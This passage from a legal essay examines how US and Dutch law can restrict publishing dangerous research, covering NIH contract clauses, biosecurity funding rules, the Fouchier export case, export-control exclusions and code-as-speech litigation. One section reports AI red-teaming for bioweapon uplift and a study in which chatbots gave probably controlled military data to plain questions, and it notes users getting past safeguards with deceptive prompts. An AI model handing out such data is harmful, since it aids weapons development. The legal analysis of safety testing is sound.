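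Neither case involved scientific results. The closest case is *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (*Stanford v. Sullivan*), decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in 1991. NIH had offered two institutions about $1.5 million each for five years of research on an artificial heart. Its contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. If the contracting officer objected, the researcher could file a claim, which the same officer had another 60 days to decide. After that, the researcher could only sue. Stanford objected to the clause, so NIH withdrew the contract and gave it to Saint Louis University.

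Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford four months after *Rust*. He held that the clause was a prior restraint and that the First Amendment protects scientific expression as it protects political speech. The government conceded that it could not impose such a clause on scientists it did not fund, and Greene gave two reasons why funding made no difference.

First, the clause barred Stanford's researchers from discussing their preliminary results anywhere, even on their own time or with other funding, whereas the clinic staff in *Rust* could talk about abortion outside the funded project.

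Greene also relied on a passage in *Rust* that treats universities as a traditional sphere of free expression, where vague or overbroad funding conditions are invalid. The clause covered findings that "could create erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety", or that might have adverse effects on the agency. He asked who would decide that a conclusion was wrong, and how likely the threat had to be. A cautious scientist would publish only what the officer had approved. He ordered NIH to award Stanford the contract without the clause.

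Greene's point about vagueness is stronger than his point about reach. In *Rust*, a doctor could speak about abortion outside the project because the subject existed independently of it. A measurement made with NIH's money, however, is a product of the project wherever the scientist discusses it. Greene was right if "outside the programme" refers to when and where the scientist speaks, but if it refers to where the data came from, the clause stayed largely within the programme. The Supreme Court's 2013 decision does not resolve this, because the pledge against prostitution did not involve data the government had paid for.

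A lawyer defending a review clause today would argue that the scientist accepted it freely and that the results would not exist without public money. She could add that the government is free to have its own employees do the work. Greene rejected that last argument because it would apply to almost any activity. He warned that federal money supports so much of American life that the government's reading of *Rust* would invite censorship wherever the money went. Kraemer and Gostin said it was unclear whether such clauses were valid, but called them "arguably unconstitutional".

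If NIH paid for the invented virus table, the details of the clause would matter a good deal. A clause would avoid most of Greene's objections to vagueness, though not his objection to prior restraint, if it covered only measurements of listed viruses, set a short deadline, stated what the reviewer must find, and put the burden of going to court on the government. A clause letting an official block anything "harmful to biosecurity" would repeat the faults of the heart contract. Evans and colleagues argue that catastrophic risks can justify some censorship of science, but they would not leave the decision to an agency weighing costs and benefits on its own without outside oversight, which is almost exactly the power NIH's contracting officer had.

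Stanford also argued that no statute authorized the clause, but Greene held that the department's broad power to make research contracts was enough. Under his reasoning, an agency needs much less authority from Congress to write a contract term than to issue a rule binding everyone, though a single trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

Fouchier would have had a weaker constitutional claim than Stanford. In its second decision on the prostitution pledge, in 2020, the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. On that reasoning, Erasmus could not have challenged a review clause in an NIH grant for work in Rotterdam. *Science* and its American readers have First Amendment rights, but they were not parties to the grant.

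A review clause that requires security approval before publication can also cause research to lose its exclusion from American export controls. A university might then need a licence to show the work to some of its foreign students.

### Funding rules from 2012 to 2026

On March 28, 2012, the day before the board met for its second review, the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern". It covered seven kinds of experiment on a short list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu. Agencies had to review the research they funded, identify projects of concern and agree with the scientists on a plan to reduce the risks. The plan could change the experiment or set out how the scientists would communicate the results, and the agency could write it into the grant.

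NIH checked 785 projects that used the listed agents and designated 10 as research of concern. Seven of those involved influenza.

The policy gave officials little new power over papers. If a plan did not reduce the risk enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or stop paying for it. Classification still had to follow NSDD-189. Evans and colleagues quote a 2017 paper, written for a National Academy of Sciences committee, which found that it was "exceedingly difficult" to control results that scientists intended to publish, unless their funding terms restricted them.

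The government then shifted attention from papers to experiments. In October 2014 it paused funding for studies that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, partly out of fear of laboratory accidents. Guidance issued in 2017 set up a pre-funding review of work that might create a pandemic pathogen. It again mentioned classification and voluntary redaction for papers. A May 2024 policy combined these rules and covered more pathogens. It encouraged but did not require oversight of purely computational work, such as building biological models.

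President Trump's order of May 5, 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which had not yet taken full effect. The order also paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. It ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries where the government considers oversight inadequate.

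An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Recipients must also certify that they do not take part in prohibited research abroad, even if someone else pays for it. That condition extends beyond the funded project, but it applies to laboratory work, so it is easier to defend than the pledge in the HIV case.

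The government's new rules on which pathogen studies it will fund, which Reardon covered in 2026, came well after the 120 days had passed. Marc Lipsitch worries that officials could apply them too loosely or too strictly, a concern similar to Greene's complaint about the heart contract. The legal consequences are probably different, though, because the government has much more freedom to refuse to fund an experiment than to stop a scientist from publishing one it has already funded.

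Federal funding rules don't cover companies or other institutions that receive no federal money. Gottron and Shea noted in 2012 that the federal government paid for about 53% of basic research and 42% of applied research in the United States. Since 2014, some rules have also applied to privately funded projects at institutions that receive federal grants.

To address this gap, the 2025 order called for a strategy to govern dangerous research done without federal money, and for a legislative proposal wherever officials lacked the authority to carry out that strategy.

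Lists of pathogens also leave gaps. Gottron and Shea doubted that the 2012 policy would have identified a 2001 mousepox experiment that unexpectedly raised concerns about smallpox, a related virus.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had not funded Fouchier's work and saw an export licence as its only instrument, according to slides posted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. European Union Regulation 428/2009 required a licence to send listed dual-use goods and technology outside the EU, and the list included highly pathogenic bird flu virus and the technology for developing or producing it. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending the detailed findings abroad would need a permit, CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

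Fouchier said he would never apply for an export permit for a scientific manuscript because doing so would set a precedent. He relied on the regulation's exemption for basic scientific research. But CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* records that he also said the work would help with surveillance and with developing vaccines and drugs, and the ministry replied that the exemption did not apply. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence. He applied under protest on April 24, the day after the government held an international expert meeting on the paper, and received an unconditional licence three days later.

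Erasmus went to court anyway to challenge the principle. The regulation defines basic scientific research as work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". In *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, Charatsis recounts that Fouchier argued his main aim was to learn what lets a flu virus travel through the air. Fouchier also invoked the exemption for information in the public domain, since other scientists had already published the methods he used.

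The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). It also held that courts must read the exemptions strictly, and that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic.

The court was right not to leave the decision to scientists, since anyone could then avoid the rule by describing the work as basic. But its reading of "practical goal" seems too broad. Most experiments are meant to make something happen, but the definition depends on the work's main purpose. If achieving a result in the laboratory counts as a practical aim, very little experimental biology is exempt. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*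 (2015) reports that Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, sometimes wondered whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, because scientists now think about applications from the start.

Virologists worried about how many papers the ruling would cover. Fouchier estimated that hundreds of papers a year on the listed pathogens would need permits. He also pointed out that the list did not include H7N9, a bird flu that had caused 135 known human infections in China that year, so the ruling would not affect his planned work on it.

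In 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem judgment without deciding whether the work was basic research. It said the lower court should not have heard the dispute, because Fouchier had received an unconditional licence and winning could not have improved his position. The appeal court would not rule merely to guide future cases.

Charatsis sees the outcome as support for a basic idea of export control, that a licence requirement is not a ban. That distinction matters less in American free-speech law. Requiring permission to publish is a prior restraint even if officials always grant permission, and Greene wrote in the Stanford case that a temporary restraint can also violate the First Amendment. An American agency that copied the Dutch approach would have to defend the licence requirement itself, even if it approved the paper in three days.

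Van der Bruggen said that most people involved still believed Dutch scientists needed a licence. He added that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally require one, but online publication would send it around the world within minutes. A scientist who wants a ruling on the exemption must either go to court before accepting a licence, which could delay the paper for years, or publish without one and risk prosecution.

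## Export rules on pathogen technology and the exclusion for published research

American export law did not require Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in Wisconsin, to get the kind of licence that Ron Fouchier had to seek in the Netherlands. Under Commerce Department guidance at the time, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, researchers could send a paper to a foreign journal without a licence because they intended to publish it. But the department controls information about producing dangerous viruses when its owner keeps it private.

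### What the Commerce Department controls

The biological entries on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control list cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, genetically modified organisms and "genetic elements" such as genes. Any gene specific to a listed virus is covered, according to *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms*, a compliance page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs. A gene from a listed bacterium is covered only if it is a significant health hazard or could make an organism more able to cause disease.

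Those entries cover physical material, and separate entries for "technology" cover information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* requires licences for technology to produce or dispose of the listed organisms and toxins. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on producing Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza virus.

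It is uncertain whether functional data count as technology. If the virus in the invented table were on the list, the laboratory could call the table a record of observations, since it does not explain how to grow or build the virus. BIS could reply that each row contains a genetic sequence needed to make that variant. That argument is stronger for the sequences than for the spread measurements, although the measurements are what make the table dangerous.

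The list also includes software designed for certain machines that assemble DNA, if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The Bureau of Industry and Security added this entry in 2021. A biological model that proposes sequences but was not designed for such a machine would probably fall outside it.

### Licences, deemed exports and penalties

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on the destination. The Australia Group, which has 43 members including the United States, keeps common lists of items useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Until December 2023, American exporters needed a licence to send listed pathogens and related technology even to other members. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved about 1,000 applications for these licences in 2021 and denied none. It dropped most of the requirement in *Allied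 Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023). Two toxins and the technology for producing them still need a licence for every country. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) identifies the toxins as ricin and saxitoxin.

For countries outside the Group, BIS decides case by case whether an export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon, and refuses the licence if it would. Officials consider the stated use, the recipient's reliability, the country's record on weapons and the risk that someone will divert the item. They generally deny applications for Russia and Belarus.

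The deemed-export rule covers conversation as well as files. An American who describes controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Boston has exported it to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Giving the colleague a password, knowing that it will let her see a controlled file, requires the same permission as sending her the file.

*Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, a lawyer's post on an online forum, lists fines of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction for violating the export rules. The website PolicyRisk lists a maximum penalty of $1 million and 20 years in prison for a willful criminal violation.

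The State Department runs a stricter system for military items, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military purposes, along with "technical data", the information needed to design, develop, produce or operate military items. As Bloomfield and colleagues explain, an exporter needs State Department approval for almost any release of such data to a foreign person. Exemptions for some exports to Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. Ordinary research on natural viruses would usually fall under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) instead.

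### The same file, private and public

Two exclusions place most open science outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains the current text of both.

Section 734.7 excludes unclassified technology and software that is "published", meaning that the public can get it and may pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript or "computer-readable dataset" that a scientist sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, if the scientist intends to make it public once a journal accepts it.

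Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A university laboratory that plans to publish the virus table could therefore e-mail it abroad today without a licence.

Suppose a company made the measurements and has kept them private, the virus is on the list, and BIS counts the table as technology. On Monday an employee e-mails the table to a colleague in Brazil, which is not in the Australia Group. The company needed a licence for that, and BIS can penalize it for not having one. On Tuesday the company posts the same table on its public website. The table is then outside the EAR, and anyone may send it to Brazil. Section 734.7 does not require the company to ask BIS before posting.

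Other ways of sharing the company's table give different results:

| What the company does with the table | Probable result under the EAR |
|---|---|
| E-mails it to an American in Boston | Not an export |
| E-mails it to a scientist in Canada | An export, but usually without a licence requirement |
| Shows it on a screen in Boston to a Brazilian visitor | A deemed export to Brazil, which needs a licence |
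| Lets approved scientists log in to see it, including one in Brazil | An export to Brazil, which needs a licence |
| Posts it for everyone | Outside the EAR |

Export law is therefore a poor tool for controlling open data, and it burdens careful owners more than careless ones. Under a note to section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep them restricted or proprietary. A laboratory that vets everyone who requests its data may then need licences for some of its foreign users, though it would need none if it made the data public.

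Grant terms can have the same effect. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* says that a project loses the fundamental-research exclusion if the university accepts a clause that bars foreigners from taking part. A clause requiring security approval before publication suspends the exclusion only until the researchers are free to publish. A sponsor can review the work solely to protect patents or its own proprietary information without affecting the exclusion, as long as patent review causes only a temporary delay.

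Publishing research seems to end export control even if it breaches the terms of a grant. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) discussed a researcher whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. If he published without clearance, he might face penalties under other laws, but the EAR would not apply. BIS has since rewritten the exclusions, but the one in section 734.7 still depends on whether the public can get the information, not on whether the person who released it had permission.

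The exclusion for published research doesn't cover everything connected with that research. According to guidance from the University of Mississippi, a scientist whose results are public may still need a licence to send controlled equipment to a foreign collaborator. The scientist may also need one to send a sample of a listed virus.

Even without the exclusions, export law would do little about dangers inside the country. Sending technology from one American to another within the United States is not an export, so the EAR would not stop an American with bad intentions from getting the table from an owner willing to share it.

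### Foreign experts who test AI models

The rules on private information have complicated AI safety testing. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Testers write prompts, record the answers and report how easily a user can get round the safeguards. Some of that material may be controlled technology or technical data, and many of the leading specialists are foreign, so a company may need a licence to share it with them. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export controls hinder work meant to prevent biological weapons. A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests in weeks. A company can delay its release, use only American testers or risk breaking the law.

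The problem under the EAR is narrower than one of the paper's examples suggests. In that example, an American in Manhattan shares prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian, which counts as an export to Canada. But Canada belongs to the Australia Group, so the company would usually need no licence unless the prompts concerned ricin or saxitoxin. The paper acknowledges that this may be enough for companies whose foreign staff come mainly from member countries. The delays would mostly affect testers from other countries, and tests involving militarized agents, for which the ITAR give Canadians no exemption.

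A separate part of the EAR bars Americans anywhere in the world from knowingly providing a service that "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. An American who tests a model by persuading it to describe steps towards a weapon might worry that she has broken this rule. The authors think she has not, which seems right, since her purpose is to help the model's developer block such answers. In December 2025 they were still asking BIS to confirm this.

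They give little evidence of actual harm and do not identify a test that the rules delayed or weakened. They do cite OpenAI, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in an October 2025 submission to the White House. OpenAI asked for a general authorization to run such tests without individual licences. OpenAI would benefit from lighter regulation, but it also knows how its own testing works.

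Bloomfield and colleagues propose that both agencies publish guidance on which licences testers need, set deadlines for deciding their applications, and confirm that good-faith testing does not violate the rule on Americans' activities. They also propose a licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR for approved testing organizations. The agencies could limit these to foreigners from low-risk countries and require the organizations to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. Both agencies can already grant authorizations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people, which should help a company with a stable team. The proposed changes would loosen restrictions on speech, so they raise no obvious First Amendment problem.

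The paper does not call for abolishing the controls. If a public model gives controlled information to foreigners, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export, and the paper argues that this risk encourages companies to test their models carefully.

### When a model's answer is controlled technology

That risk exists only if a model's answer can itself be a controlled export. In *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute argue that it can. Both sets of regulations define controlled information by what people need it for, so it does not matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

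The institute tested this by asking models from four leading American developers plain questions, without tricks, about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information in at least one category that the institute judged would probably count as controlled technical data, and a specialist who had done such classifications for the State Department agreed. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, and they have not disclosed the categories, so the results show little about biology in particular.

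A developer would probably rely on the exclusion for published information, since models learn largely from public text. Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered public facts into something that nobody has published. Judge Warren made a similar point in 1979 about Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Khawam and Schnabel also argue that answering one customer is not publishing to everyone, though this argument is weaker for a free chatbot that gives nearly the same answer to anyone who asks. The ITAR exclusion is narrower than the EAR's because it depends on listed channels, such as bookshops and libraries. An answer might therefore be excluded from the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

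The EAR also require an exporter, the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that, for a model whose weights stay private, the best candidate is the company that develops and runs it, because the company decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company is not automatically excused if a user gets past the safeguards with deceptive prompts.

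This analysis would be almost impossible to follow literally. A specialist can spend hours deciding whether one document is controlled, and whether sharing it requires a licence depends on the reader's nationality and location, which an online user can lie about. Just Security's article therefore recommends that the agencies concentrate on the most sensitive subjects and consider whether foreign models offer the same information. Companies can comply more easily when the users are their own foreign employees, because they can adopt the technology control plans that universities and defense contractors already use, which include staff screening, training and logs of who used the model.

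It is less certain that the technology entries cover a biological model's output than a chatbot's. A chatbot can write out a method for producing a toxin, which is clearly the kind of information the entries cover. A biological model returns a sequence or a predicted score, which raises the same doubt as the virus table. Separately, remote access to a model may count as an export regardless of what the model returns. That question arose with the June 2026 Commerce order on Anthropic's models.

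### Could BIS narrow the publication exclusion?

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the present exclusions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), and it can rewrite them. According to its introduction, that part of the regulations sets out how far the government has used its export powers, not how far those powers extend.

BIS has already narrowed the exclusion for published information once since 2018. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), section 734.7 denied the exclusion only to certain encryption software. The current text, in eCFR's *Published*, also denies it to computer files ready for a machine to use in making a gun. These files remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online.

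BIS could add an exception to the exclusion for published research, covering datasets that link the sequences of listed viruses to how well they spread. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts rules made under it from the usual requirement to invite public comment first, and BIS used that exemption when it relaxed the Australia Group licences in 2023. BIS would also have to amend section 734.8, or a university laboratory could still release such a dataset as fundamental research. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* suggests that Commerce could override that exclusion in the same rule that adds an item to the list, though its author admits to having no background in administrative law.

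BIS's claim to authority looks fairly strong. People abroad can download a file from a public website, so posting it is easy to describe as an export. The EAR already treat some encryption software this way unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorized foreign downloads. The forum post also quotes a federal appeals court, which wrote in 2021 that Commerce's decisions to list an item are "in effect judicially unreviewable". But a court could still hear a First Amendment claim, because judges usually allow constitutional challenges unless Congress has very clearly barred them.

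BIS would have a much harder time under the First Amendment, because requiring a licence before the laboratory posts the virus table would probably be a content-based prior restraint. BIS could answer that the laboratory remains free to give the table to Americans. But to do that online, the laboratory would have to check the nationality of everyone who wanted the file. Some laboratories would not post their data at all, and a rule aimed at foreigners would then cut off American readers too.

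The licensing procedure would also be hard to defend. Courts expect clear standards when a licence covers speech, but BIS decides biological licences case by case, using an open-ended list of factors. ECRA's limits on judicial review protect BIS when a company argues that the agency has misread the statute, but in a First Amendment case they would help the laboratory show that the scheme lacks the necessary safeguards.

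BIS's best defense would be that it is concerned with what a machine does with a file. The gun exception fits that defense because it covers only files ready for a machine to use. An exception for the virus table would fit less well. Whether the government can separate a file's function from its meaning was also central to the litigation over encryption exports.

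## Encryption code and 3D-printed gun files: when code counts as speech

In the early 1990s the State Department kept encryption software on its munitions list, alongside tanks and missiles. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American intelligence agencies did not want foreigners to get better at hiding their messages. Exporting the software required a licence, and officials came to treat posting it on the internet as export. An engineer, a mathematician and a law professor each challenged these controls in court, and judges had to decide whether a file that runs a machine can also be speech.

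Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python that other programmers can read. Before a computer runs it, another program usually translates it into object code, a string of ones and zeros that hardly anyone reads. Much of the later argument depends on that difference.

### The book and the disk

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs. Officials said he could export the book freely, but they then told him that a disk holding the same code was a munition and needed a licence.

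Karn sued, and in 1996 Judge Charles Richey of the federal trial court in Washington ruled against him in *Karn v. Department of State*. Richey held that the Arms Export Control Act barred him from reviewing the decision to put the disk on the list, so he considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code, and he applied the O'Brien test for acts that mix conduct with expression. He found that the government's interest was unrelated to expression because it feared that foreigners would run the code, whether or not they read it, and he upheld the rule.

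The result follows from Richey's reasoning because the disk, unlike the book, was ready for a computer. It still looks odd, since anyone could have typed in the code from the book. Under Richey's reasoning, an agency could also let a laboratory print the invented virus table in a journal and still require a licence for the data file.

Karn appealed, but late in 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption software from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. Like Richey, Clinton wrote in his order that the government controlled the software for what it could do, not for any information in it. The appeals court sent Karn's case back because of the change, and no higher court ruled on his First Amendment claim.

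### Why a cryptographer's source code was speech

As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code, and he wanted to publish both. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. By the time the trial court ruled in 1997, the Commerce Department's rules applied, and the judge held that they were a prior restraint. Her order against enforcing them did not take effect while the government appealed, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals finds that the Export Administration Regulations*.

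Bernstein won again on appeal, by two votes to one, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers write source code for one another to read, and that it lets them state an idea exactly, test it and have colleagues check it. She compared it to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. But she did not hold that all software is speech. She expressed no opinion on object code, because the court had no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas.

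Fletcher then found that the export rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication. They set no firm deadline for a final decision and no clear standard for refusing a licence. A licensing scheme for speech is unconstitutional without such safeguards, so the court did not need to choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny.

The other two judges were less sure that source code is comparable to equations. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but, according to Internet Library, found merit in the dissent. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he saw encryption source code as a tool for building something. In his view, a professor might show colleagues an encryption machine he had built, but its purpose was still to encrypt messages.

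Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption source code on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. A trial judge ruled for the government in 1998, reasoning that the code was mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

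The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate, as programmers do with source code. Fletcher had looked at how cryptographers actually used their code, but the Sixth Circuit reasoned more broadly that all source code is speech because programmers can use it to exchange ideas. The court held that the code's ability to run a computer bears on how far the government may regulate it, and that intermediate scrutiny was the right test. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

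### How the encryption cases ended

None of these cases reached a final judgment on whether the rules were constitutional. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to have a larger panel rehear Bernstein's case, and Chief Judge Hug withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000, before the rehearing, the Commerce Department changed its rules to let people post encryption source code publicly without permission, as long as they told the government where it was. U.S. software companies had lobbied for looser rules for years because they could not export the kind of encryption that foreign competitors were selling.

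The larger panel never heard the case. In April 2000 the court sent it back to the trial judge, and Bernstein amended his complaint to argue that the new rules were still too burdensome, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. He lost in 2003 because he faced no concrete threat of enforcement.

The *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn and binds no court, though lawyers still cite it to argue that code is speech. *Junger* binds the federal courts of Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. The Supreme Court never had a live dispute to decide, and the Commerce Department kept the power to tighten the rules again.

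### A program that unlocks DVDs

The next major case concerned a law of Congress rather than an export rule. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids distributing tools for bypassing copy protection. A trial judge ordered him to take the program down and stop linking to copies elsewhere. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, affirmed the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

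That court asked who was communicating with whom. A programmer giving commands to a computer is not speaking in the First Amendment's sense, but one showing code to another programmer presumably is. This includes object code, the court said, because a trained reader can get information from it too. What a program conveys to an ordinary user may or may not be speech. The court took this last point from its own ruling a year earlier in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, which concerned a program that issued signals to buy and sell futures, which its sellers wanted customers to follow mechanically.

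Corley's code therefore counted as speech, but he lost. The court found that the law applied to DeCSS because it could unlock a DVD, regardless of what a programmer might learn from it. The court therefore treated the law as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. The ruling, still good law in the Second Circuit, is the clearest example of a court accepting that a file is speech but allowing the government to suppress it because of what it does.

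### Gun files and the State Department

Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printed guns, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether the ITAR, the export rules for military items, covered them. The Cato Institute, which supported the company in court, writes in *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Dep’t of State* that the department considered posting the files an export because foreigners could download them.

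The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction against the rule. The trial judge refused, treating the rule as content-neutral, and thought it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, affirmed the refusal by two votes to one.

The majority weighed the harms of a mistaken ruling on the injunction. It found that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the company of its rights only for a time, while wrongly granting it might permanently damage national security, because no one could recall the files once they were online. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the rule was valid, so the headline of Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* is misleading.

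Judge Warren had reasoned the same way about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, and the argument is too broad here for the same reason. The Fifth Circuit's version may matter more to an agency, because it came from an appeals court and concerned a file that people could copy without limit. Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, considered the restriction a content-based prior restraint. She also doubted that Congress had meant its arms export law to cover an American posting information on an American website.

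The State Department settled the case in June 2018, before a trial on the merits, agreeing to let the company publish its files and to pay almost $40,000 of its legal costs. A group of states led by Washington sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked it on July 31, hours before the company planned to publish. In 2019 he set aside the department's decision to allow publication because officials had not properly explained it or given Congress the notice required by law.

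The federal government then moved most gun files to the Commerce Department's list. The EAR's exception for machine-ready gun files dates from that move. The states challenged the move too, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed it because Congress had barred the courts from reviewing it. The states' suits were about how agencies must make decisions, so they did not settle whether a gun file is speech.

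### New Jersey's law and the Third Circuit

Without waiting for the federal litigation, New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed in July 2018 to stop offering the files to people in the state, and the legislature passed a criminal law that November, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The law forbids giving an unlicensed person in New Jersey a digital model that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or a gun part. The company now checks who its visitors are and turns away unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States. A laboratory would have to do roughly the same if BIS required a licence for posting the virus table.

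The company challenged the law, and courts in Texas and New Jersey disagreed for years over which of them should hear the case. A New Jersey judge dismissed it in 2023 because the company had not explained in its complaint what the files were or what they expressed. He invited the company to add those facts, but it declined. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously affirmed the dismissal.

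Code can be speech, wrote Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, but a court may not assume that it is, because all code is functional. Purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment altogether. Whoever claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Courts are to look at five things:

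- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Krause rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with music. She reasoned that playing or writing music is always expressive, but code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it is an excellent way to teach bank robbery. She also refused to treat the files as speech merely because they contain information. The company had relied on *Sorrell*, the pharmacy-records case, but she read that opinion's line about information as a remark outside the holding.

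She thought a closer comparison was to navigational charts, which some courts have treated as products rather than as expression. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those courts were deciding whether people could sue a chart's publisher over a crash, not whether a government could stop the chart's publication. Her comparison could also matter for scientific data, since a table of measurements is more like a chart than a program is.

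The court applied very little of its test. In their complaint, the plaintiffs listed file formats and alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but they did not specify which files could program a printer or what any of them conveyed. Some files, such as plain-text notes on federal gun law, were clearly outside New Jersey's ban. The court therefore did not choose a level of scrutiny or decide whether the law was content-based or a prior restraint.

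The court did reject the claim that the law was too vague. The ban covers only digital models that can program a printer to make a gun, and a jury can decide whether a given file meets that description. An agency drafting a rule for biological files could take the same approach by naming the kind of file and what a machine must be able to do with it.

Commentators drew nearly opposite conclusions from the ruling. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by Everytown Law, which supported New Jersey in the case, stressed that the publisher must prove that the code is expressive. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that technology companies now had a better chance of protecting their code, since the court had accepted that code can be speech. Everytown's title overstates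 the ruling, because the court found the complaint too thin to assess and did not find the law constitutional.

The company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue that the Third Circuit considered the code's function at the wrong stage. They say a court should first accept that communicative code is speech, and then consider its function when deciding whether the government may regulate it. They point out that courts treat threats and incitement this way. Both do practical harm, but judges still ask what the First Amendment allows the government to punish.

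Blackman and Flores's argument about the order of the steps is good, but their claim that this case is ideal for settling it is much less convincing. *Junger* was about source code that a professor had written for teaching, whereas here nobody has explained what most of the files are. Blackman and Flores also complain that people with unfamiliar technology will need something close to expert testimony just to file a suit, but the trial judge had asked their clients only for a clearer description of their own files.

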